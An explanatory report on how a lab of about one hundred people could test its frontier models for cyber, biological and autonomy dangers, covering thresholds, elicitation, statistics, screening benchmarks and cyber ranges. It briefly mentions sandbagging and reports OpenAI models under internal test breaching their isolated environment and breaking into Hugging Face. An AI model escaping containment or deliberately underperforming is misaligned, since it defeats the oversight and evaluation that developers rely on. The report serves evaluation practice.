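# Can an AI lab of one hundred people adequately test its own models for dangerous capabilities?

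## What a dangerous capability evaluation has to show

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and governments and independent organisations also run them. Most of the effort goes into three domains. Cyber evaluations measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Biological evaluations measure whether it can help someone make and use a biological weapon. Autonomy evaluations measure how much long, unsupervised work a model can complete, especially AI research, and whether it could copy itself onto other machines and keep running there.

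A small lab here is a developer with about one hundred employees in total that trains models at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models. Its models can be as dangerous as a large company's, because the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of the developer's size. Whether so few people can test such models adequately depends on what the tests have to establish.

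### From a score to a release decision

Developers connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer says it must add new safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine, usually for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. OpenAI's biological threshold is typical. A model counts as "High" if it can give someone with only basic training in a relevant field meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans.

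A developer can therefore release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions. If the model is above the threshold, the developer must build stronger defences against theft and misuse before releasing it, or withhold it. To avoid this work, a developer needs a rule-out claim, meaning a claim, backed by tests, that the model lacks a given dangerous capability.

Small labs have especially good reason to rely on rule-out claims, because safeguards also require staff. Several of the newer developers also release open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run it privately. After such a release, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The case for release then depends almost entirely on the rule-out claim.

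### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators in all three domains follow much the same steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes most of them. The British government's AI Safety Institute published it before being renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. Writing one takes domain specialists and often, as AISI points out, highly sensitive information about the routes and the people who might take them. The most common fault is a missing route. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A threat model can also omit risks because nobody looked beyond the familiar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*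 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, and most scored near zero on commitments to search for risks they had not already named.

Evaluators then turn the threat model into tasks. Cyber evaluations commonly use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, so that a computer can score the attempt. For written answers, domain experts draw up a marking guide and another AI model does the marking, once evaluators have checked its marks against human ones. This work requires subject experts and engineers who can build a working test environment. Many tasks are proxies, because testing directly whether a model can cause mass harm would itself be dangerous. A proxy may be easier or harder than the real task, or differ from it in other ways. Tasks can also fail because the software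 breaks or because the model has already seen the answers in its training data.

A model's score of 40% means little without a human baseline, which measures how well or how quickly people do the same task. Evaluators have to recruit and pay participants and spend weeks organising the work. The result depends on whether participants may use the internet, how much time they get, what incentive they have to try hard, and how much they already know. The same model looks more dangerous when compared with bored students than with world-class experts. If the concern is that a model could help a human attacker, evaluators may also run an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. AISI considers these trials too slow and demanding to cover every capability of concern.

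Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. The methods include better prompts, repeated attempts, further training on similar problems, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. Evaluators also need a version of the model that does not refuse, or a way around the refusals, because otherwise they will mistake refusals for inability. Elicitation requires engineers who are good at making models work, deep access to the model, and compute. Weak elicitation produces scores that are too low. Scores can also be too high if evaluators tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks.

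The next step is to run the evaluation, which takes compute and reliable infrastructure. Evaluators must set the number of attempts the model gets at each task and its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a long intrusion scores zero, the same as a model that couldn't start it.

Somebody has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because scores can mislead. A model may score zero because a tool crashed, because it refused the task, or because it gave a correct answer in the wrong format. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may pass because the answer had leaked. Software can flag odd cases, but judging whether a model was one step from success takes a person with the skill to complete that step.

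The last steps are to judge whether the evidence puts the model above or below the threshold, and to decide what to do. The judgement needs a rule fixed beforehand. AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, and few developers come close to that. All twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, often because they use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The decision needs a person with the authority to delay a launch. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" applied to actions as serious as pausing development, and no clear statement of who makes the final decision.

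### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

In 2024, Google's security researchers revisited CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test published by Meta, in a project called Naptime. Meta had made almost no effort to elicit the models' full abilities. Using basic elicitation techniques, the Google team raised performance on one class of tasks from 5% to 100%. A developer relying on the lower score would have wrongly ruled out the ability to do those tasks.

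A little probability shows how much depends on this. Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that there is a 30% chance the model has some dangerous capability. They test it and it fails. If their elicitation was good enough to bring the capability out nine times in ten, the failure cuts the probability from 30% to about 4%. If it would have brought the capability out only three times in ten, the probability falls to about 23%, and the team has learned almost nothing. Both teams would report the same result, a failed task. (The figures are invented. In real cases nobody knows the chance that elicitation would have worked, which is why evaluators have to argue for its strength and show their methods.)

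More runs reduce a different source of error, which is chance. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. After ten straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Pushing the limit below 1% takes 299 attempts. Even a 1% success rate can matter when an attacker can try repeatedly without penalty, as is often possible against software, because a hundred tries would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate that low is less alarming in biology, where one try may take weeks in a laboratory. However, more runs can't correct for bad elicitation. A model with a broken tool will fail all 299 attempts, and the formula will give a limit below 1% even if the model could often succeed with a working tool.

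Testing is expensive mainly because ruling out a capability takes much more work than showing that it is present. To show that a capability is present, an evaluator needs one genuine success, by any method, on a task that matters. To rule it out, the evaluator must try every serious route in the threat model, with methods as good as a determined attacker's, enough times to rule out chance, and leave a margin for techniques that people will invent after release. AISI, which by its own account had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could say its elicitation came close to drawing out a model's full capabilities. It also judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

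A developer that says it has ruled out a dangerous capability can therefore honestly claim only that the model stayed well below the threshold, under elicitation of a stated strength and over stated routes to harm. An easier test can sometimes show this for a very weak model, but a model close to the threshold needs a full evaluation with realistic tasks, strong elicitation and a comparison with humans.

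### A working standard of adequacy

There is no agreed definition of adequate testing. AISI offered its account to start a conversation and said it was not making robust recommendations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies, and notes that xAI and Magic, a coding-model developer, rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most of the others do. Legislators have their own definitions, which are covered later. The rest of this report uses its own standard, which has six conditions.

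1. Coverage of the threat. The tasks reach every serious route to harm in the threat model, and the lab names any route it left out.

2. Strength of elicitation. The lab tries at least as hard as a capable attacker would, with the access that attacker would have. For an open-weight model this includes further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can do it.

3. Enough runs to tell a real difference from noise. A score of 50% on fifty tasks has a margin of error of about fourteen percentage points either way, so it cannot place a model below a threshold set at 60%.

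4. Results before the decision. AISI put its quick automated tests at a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and its deepest assessments at several weeks. A lab that finishes training on Monday and releases on Friday has ruled out only what the quick tests can rule out.

5. Secure handling. The lab keeps the model contained during testing and protects the tasks, the transcripts and any hazardous information in them. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test found a hole in their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reported for the Chinese outlet Huxiu.

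6. A reader able to challenge the result. Somebody with the relevant expertise, and no stake in the launch date, sees enough of the methods and transcripts to disagree.

These conditions are stricter about testing than many developers' policies, but they leave out much else, such as company governance, which makes up a good part of the scheme that Stelling and colleagues used. The twelve policies scored between 8% and 34% on that broader scheme, with a median of 18%. Those scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a lab could test better or worse than its policy requires.

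### Which labs are this small

The best-documented case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. It has the resources of a frontier lab but no public record of frontier results. In August 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that it had "over 50 employees" in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and had raised $7 billion. A month earlier, the company had announced that an investment from Nvidia would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). It had no product at that point, and in late August one of its investors said a first model was days away.

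Arcee AI, in San Francisco, spent about $20 million training four open-weight models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*. The sum covers salaries as well as compute, data and operations, according to Dina (2026) in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. At an assumed $200,000 per person, one hundred people would cost $20 million a year and leave nothing for compute, so the team that built the models was almost certainly smaller. This is an inference about 2025, not a headcount. Arcee raised new money in September 2026 and may have grown since.

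Two other young companies train at similar or larger scale. Reflection AI released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in October 2026 and has compute agreements worth billions of dollars (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab trained its first open-weights model, which has 975 billion parameters, from scratch (*Inkling*, 2026). Without a dated headcount, neither company belongs on a list of small labs, but both are relevant to how quickly a newcomer can reach this scale.

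A lab's headcount no longer shows how close it is to the frontier, because the scarce input is compute, and a lab can buy compute without hiring in proportion. Daniel Levy, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, said, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer." Chipmakers have become willing to finance such computers. Evaluation does not scale in the same way. A cluster ten times larger will run more attempts, but the lab still has to recruit a virologist to assess the transcripts.

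Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Beam is further back, since it scores below the leading Chinese open models on a widely used test of command-line work, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Such a lag is a weak reason for a lab to skip heavy testing. Stronger closed models have been released without catastrophe, but they run behind their makers' safeguards, and open weights do not. Models behind the frontier can also do damage. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Arcee's chief executive told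 Garfinkle that his company is chasing GLM Flash, a model from the same family.

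## When cheap screening tests are enough

A developer whose model is far behind the frontier can sometimes avoid the cost of a full evaluation by first running screening tests, which are cheap benchmarks that show whether it needs one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for a company policy based on this idea. METR's *Published company policies* describes the template as illustrative, not as a recommendation.

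### METR's two-stage scheme

Under the template, a developer may treat its model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if three conditions hold.

1. General capability. The model scores below a cut-off on every one of a set of broad benchmarks, such as MMLU, which consists of exam questions across many subjects. The developer sets these cut-offs conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.

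2. Domain scores. The model also scores below cut-offs on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research. These cut-offs are well below the scores of human experts and of leading models.

3. Training data. The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If the model reaches even one cut-off, or the developer has used special biological data, the developer must move to the second stage, which means running full evaluations and adopting any safeguards the results warrant. A named person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company. METR accepts that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, so the rule deliberately risks false alarms, which take some weeks of work, to avoid missing a capability that could lead to deaths.

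The developer also forecasts how much more training compute would take its models past the cut-offs, and discusses the forecast with the auditor every three to six months. A small lab needs this warning more than a large one, because it probably has no evaluation team ready for when a model exceeds a cut-off.

Under METR's template, a developer that has done one full evaluation must do another when it trains a model with at least four times more effective compute than the last one fully evaluated, or when six months have passed. (Effective compute is the raw amount of computation adjusted for better training methods.) The time limit is there because prompting, tools and further training can improve an existing model. Anthropic's policy of early 2025 had the same two triggers, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's template applies them only to full evaluations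 and sets no interval for repeating the screening, which the developer runs during development and before deployment. Microsoft's policy is stricter on screening and requires it at least every six months.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab of one hundred people has trained a general-purpose model with no special biological data and wants to release the weights. METR left the cut-offs in its template blank, so the lab has to choose them. In the table below, the reference scores come from that template, and the 50% cut-off for ProtocolQA is an example figure from xAI's draft policy. The other cut-offs and all the model's scores are invented.

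| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference score | Cut-off | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 85% | 82% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 28.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 25% | 19% |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing laboratory procedures | 57.4% (GPT-4o); 79% (human experts) | 50% | 44% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 20% (GPT-4o); 38.4% (average expert) | 15% | 11% |
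| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in real code | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10% | 7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 52% |

The model scores below five of the six cut-offs but above the one for programming. The low scores don't offset the high one, so the lab must move to full evaluation. It may still be able to test some areas less than others, because METR's template doesn't require tests for a hazardous capability when there is already strong reason to think the model lacks it. Programming skill bears most directly on cyberattack and AI research, so the lab would start there and try to make a separate case for less testing in biology.

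That case would be weaker than it looks in the table. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. On a test of that size, a score of 44% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the model's underlying ability could be above the 50% cut-off. The lab would need a score of about 40% or lower to be confident that the model is below the cut-off.

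Screening of this kind takes days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the practices of its members, which are large developers. A reasonable guess is that the six tests here would take two engineers one working week, or ten person-days. They might spend four of those person-days setting up the tests, two running and repeating them, three checking for refusals, leaked answers and broken software, and one writing up the result. An agent benchmark would add time, because somebody has to build a good scaffold and read the transcripts.

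The Forum estimates that the next level of testing, for models approaching a threshold, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model. This assumes the tasks and the specialists are ready. A lab that starts looking for a virologist after its model has crossed a cut-off will take much longer.

Models from small developers already exceed cut-offs like those in the table. Arcee AI's Trinity Large Preview scored 87.2% on MMLU and 23.9% on SimpleQA, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The MMLU score alone would trigger a full evaluation.

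### Which benchmarks still discriminate

METR based its general cut-offs on the most capable models of early 2024, although a few of its reference scores come from OpenAI's o1 models, released later that year. By 2026 a competitive new model will exceed most of these cut-offs. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, where METR's reference score is 48.8%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the gap is only approximate, but no plausible difference in the questions would put the model below a 2024 cut-off.

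Several well-known tests are also saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. The Future of Life Institute recorded a 96% score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that METR suggests for screening. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its tests of this type. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also saturated the company's professional-level challenges.

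A saturated benchmark can still be used to clear a weak model. A model that scores 20% on Cybench with decent elicitation is clearly far behind one that scores 96%. A high score is less informative, because a model that is too good for the test could be anywhere between moderately capable and dangerous.

In the first half of 2026, some tests were still hard enough to measure further improvement. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software. In Anthropic's test of its own models' attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as its predecessor, but much less often than the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the company's alert level on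 RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research tasks that take a human engineer several hours each.

Biology has fewer good screening tests. GPT-5.5 beat human baselines on some tests of knowledge and fell short mainly on tasks closer to designing biological parts and automating laboratory work. A lab could still use the older question sets to rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak model, but it would need these harder tasks for a strong one.

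Stronger models have come out since, so scores on all these tests probably have less room to rise. The tests that stay useful longest as models improve also tend to be expensive, with long tasks, a working scaffold and more compute per attempt. A lab near the frontier therefore saves much less money by screening.

The lab could keep the screening useful by raising the cut-offs, using a 2026 model as the reference instead of GPT-4o. That is acceptable only if the lab has good reason to believe the newer model is safe.

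### The argument by comparison

Suppose a full evaluation finds that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a second model scores lower on both broad tests of reasoning and knowledge and tests in the relevant domain. Abilities tend to rise and fall together across models, so the second model probably lacks the capability too and needs less testing.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has a policy of presuming that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that is "definitively below the capability threshold". METR's template allows a similar argument, and a later example framework from METR (2025) includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". The law also makes some allowance for such models, as a later section explains.

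Comparing a new model with one that has already been evaluated lets a small lab use the result of an evaluation it could not have afforded. The Frontier Model Forum considers this comparison usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. It also describes a second version, in which the new model is about as capable as one that another developer made safe with particular safeguards, and the new model's developer will use similar ones.

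For a fair comparison, both models need the same style of prompting, comparable tools, and the same checks for refusals and leaked answers. If a model is far below a threshold, even a large measurement error won't change the conclusion, but the Forum warns that near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a meaningful step towards danger.

Finding a suitable reference model has become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability. Meta could not rule out that its Muse Spark model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, and relied on safeguards to reduce the risk. A small lab learns little by showing that its model is weaker than either one, because their developers never judged them safe without safeguards in those domains.

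Developers also define their thresholds differently, so a lab can choose whichever reference clears its model most easily. Its results would be more convincing if it named the reference before testing and checked that the original evaluation tested for the threshold in the lab's own policy.

Even with a good reference, general scores can be misleading if the developer has trained the new model for something narrow. A model trained mostly on genetic sequences might be good at designing proteins and bad at exam questions. METR's third condition addresses this, and the Forum makes the same exception for models that would otherwise be too small to need testing. METR has no matching exclusion for cybersecurity data. Its domain scores partly make up for this, but a developer that has trained a model specifically to find and exploit software flaws should skip screening and run a full cyber evaluation.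 New abilities cause a similar problem, so the Forum advises developers to ask specialists whether something like extended reasoning changes the threat, even when the model scores below the frontier on familiar tests.

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Arcee, for example, drew part of its instruction data from stronger "teacher" models. Distillation mainly undermines comparisons based on compute, because the resulting model has abilities that its own training compute doesn't account for. Some developers exempt models below a certain amount of training compute from assessment, and a distilled model could fall below that threshold. Measured scores are a better guide, although they can err in both directions. Imitating a teacher may raise benchmark scores more than underlying ability, which would make the screening too cautious, or it may pass on a narrow skill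 that none of the benchmarks sample, which the screening would miss. The comparison still works reasonably well if the lab tests each dangerous domain directly and ignores compute.

Open release weakens the argument more. The lab can no longer rely on having safeguards similar to those of the comparison model, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. It can only compare its model with one that was safe without any safeguards, even after an attacker had trained it further. Few published evaluations of closed models try to show this.

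A lab can reasonably argue that its release gives attackers nothing new if a stronger open-weight model is already available, but only if that model is at least as good at every dangerous task, including after further training. Even then, the comparison doesn't show that either model is safe. Many small labs' models would be weaker than GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox in the test described earlier, but being weaker doesn't prove they are harmless.

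The last difficulty is that a model can improve a lot after it is screened. The base version of Arcee's Trinity Large, not yet trained to follow instructions, scored 82.6% on MMLU and 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After what Arcee called a relatively light phase of further training, it scored 87.2% and 63.3%. Differences in how Arcee posed the questions may explain part of the gain. Even so, with the 85% cut-off in the worked example, the base model would pass the MMLU screening and the further-trained version would fail.

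Arcee AI later made *Trinity-Large-Thinking* by training the same base further in step-by-step reasoning and in working as an agent. Outsiders with enough compute can do similar work on any open base model. A lab that plans to publish weights should therefore screen the strongest version it can produce and leave a margin for the capabilities others will add. Repeating the tests six months after such a release is useful only as a warning.

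### What smaller developers have published

Magic, which develops coding models, has a policy that resembles METR's scheme. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. Magic has committed to halting development if the evaluations are not ready in time. Its engineering team runs the benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers, and reports any score above the threshold to the company's leaders and board. The board also receives a report every quarter.

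Magic's commitment to halt is stronger than what many larger companies offer, but its policy has gaps. The trigger depends on public and private coding benchmarks, which are a poor way to detect whether a model could help with biological weapons, one of the possible threats Magic lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count Magic among the companies that commit to full elicitation. Magic also assigns the testing to its engineers, whereas most frontier developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, separate the people who assess a model from those who build it. The policy describes a plan for testing but includes no results.

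Arcee's technical report on Trinity Large contains results only for general ability. For the instruction-trained model, Arcee reported results on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA, a mathematics competition and two versions of MMLU. It reported no dangerous capability evaluations for cyberattack, biological weapons or autonomy.

Reflection AI, the company behind Beam, advertised for a safety lead who would check every release against the lab's risk thresholds before it shipped. The advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, is evidence that the company planned to have someone do these checks, but it is not a test result.

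The best survey of European and Chinese developers is the Future of Life Institute's, which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. It found no published dangerous capability evaluations for Mistral Large 3, from France, or for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, from China. Z.ai published GLM-5's CyberGym score, but as a measure of usefulness rather than as part of a risk assessment. The Institute recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but found no details of the biological or chemical tests. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world, so small labs are not the only ones that publish little about their testing.

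Outside testers have supplied a little of the missing information. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 and compared it with other models in areas including mathematics, software engineering and science. In July 2025, the Chinese state research institute CAICT released evaluations of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai's other name) and rated nine of them as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymised most of the reported results, so a small lab looking for a reference model cannot match them to specific models.

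## Testing for cyberattack capability

The lab in the worked example crossed the cut-off for programming, so its first full evaluation would test cyberattack capability. Evaluators use four main kinds of test: short capture-the-flag tasks, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps, searches for unknown weaknesses in real software, and uplift trials. The first three get harder and more expensive in that order.

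### Short tasks

Evaluators can write their own capture-the-flag tasks or adapt public ones. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the institute first commissioned custom tasks, because it knew better than the organisers of public contests which risks it wanted to model, and later adapted public ones. Public tasks come with a free human baseline, since hundreds of people may have attempted them, but players also post solutions online, which can end up in a model's training data.

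To create a custom task, a lab needs a security engineer to build the vulnerable system and experts to attempt it. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on somewhat more than a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice from a Stanford project, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, timing three experts on each of ten eight-hour tasks would cost $48,000.

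Contests also allow AI to be compared with humans. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes one hosted by Hack The Box, a commercial training platform, in which 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted 36 challenges over 72 hours. People oversaw the AI teams, however, so their scores don't measure what a model can do alone.

The strongest models can solve nearly all tasks of this kind. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May 2026 it solved all six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a small token budget.

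Passing short tasks is evidence that a model has individual attack skills. Most such tasks involve a few Linux machines that can all connect to each other, with nobody watching for intruders. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Failure on short tasks is more useful to a small lab, because a model that can't do the parts of an attack after serious elicitation is unlikely to manage the whole.

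The lab should look at each skill separately because an average can hide a weakness or a strength. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model scored 100% on short tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research, but only 52% on evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 51% on evasion.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model is given a goal, such as stealing a protected database. The model must explore the network, abandon dead ends, and use what it learns on one machine to get into another.

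Ranges are much harder to build than short tasks. Ghanem says they need firewalls between machines, several operating systems, realistic monitoring tools, and clues that make sense across the whole network, so their builders must understand corporate IT, attack and defence. He suspects that good ranges are rare because the people with these skills are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges were made to train people and tend to cover one weakness each, so a model has little to explore. AISI relied on SpecterOps, an American security company, to help design and build its ranges.

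The best-known of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and must find a route that the builders deliberately left open. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so evaluators can measure partial progress. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. In December 2026 AISI published results from a third, much harder range, "Zero Energy".

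| Range | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 (average 16 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | None |
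| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as wide as three successes against six would still appear more than a third of the time. Progress on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version was stronger. Both versions were the same product with the same name, so a lab that tests an early version and releases a later one may be relying on results that no longer apply.

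The first version's failure on Cooling Tower also shows why somebody has to read the transcripts. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's scores were also still rising when it reached the token budget.

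Zero Energy, a cyber range run by AISI, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

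GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, so its true success rate there is above roughly 78%, at 95% confidence. It is less clear how far this result carries over to real companies. The range had automated protection but no security team. It was small, had no cloud systems, and lacked one of Windows' stronger defences, which didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting, so Sol's failures are a poor basis for claiming that it lacks the capability.

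The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Even so, a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The next version will test models starting outside the network separately from models starting inside it. A small lab building its first range would probably make more such mistakes and have fewer people to notice them.

### Searches for unknown vulnerabilities

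In a harder test, the model gets real, current software and must find a weakness the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day), then write a working attack (an exploit). Security companies and large developers do most of this testing. Irregular's version, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware, though models can solve some by exploiting a known weakness in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

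Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions didn't match the models' results. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Only the Elite label matched the results, since neither model solved any of those challenges. If specialists have this much trouble predicting how hard a challenge will be for a model, a small lab can't be reassured when its model fails a handful of "hard" ones.

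Testing for cyberattack capability requires vulnerability researchers to set up the targets, confirm that each weakness the model reports is real, and notify the software's maintainers. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, used ten experts to assess Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW found that the model performed worse without the running system than without the source code, so a lab can't do this test properly by giving the model only source code.

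One confirmed zero-day in important software is strong evidence of capability, whoever set up the test. A failure is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the targets and the setup. Irregular, an outside tester, reported that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company's own experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it built working attacks on both. A lab relying only on the outside test could have wrongly ruled out successful attacks on hardened targets.

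A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Vulnerability searches test the first ability, and a range like Zero Energy tests the second. A developer needs good evidence on both to rule out that a model is Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra, and by September 1 it had concluded that the model was Critical.

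### Uplift trials

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial of whether AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, classed as novice or technical, attempted three complete attack sequences covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and the rest had models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

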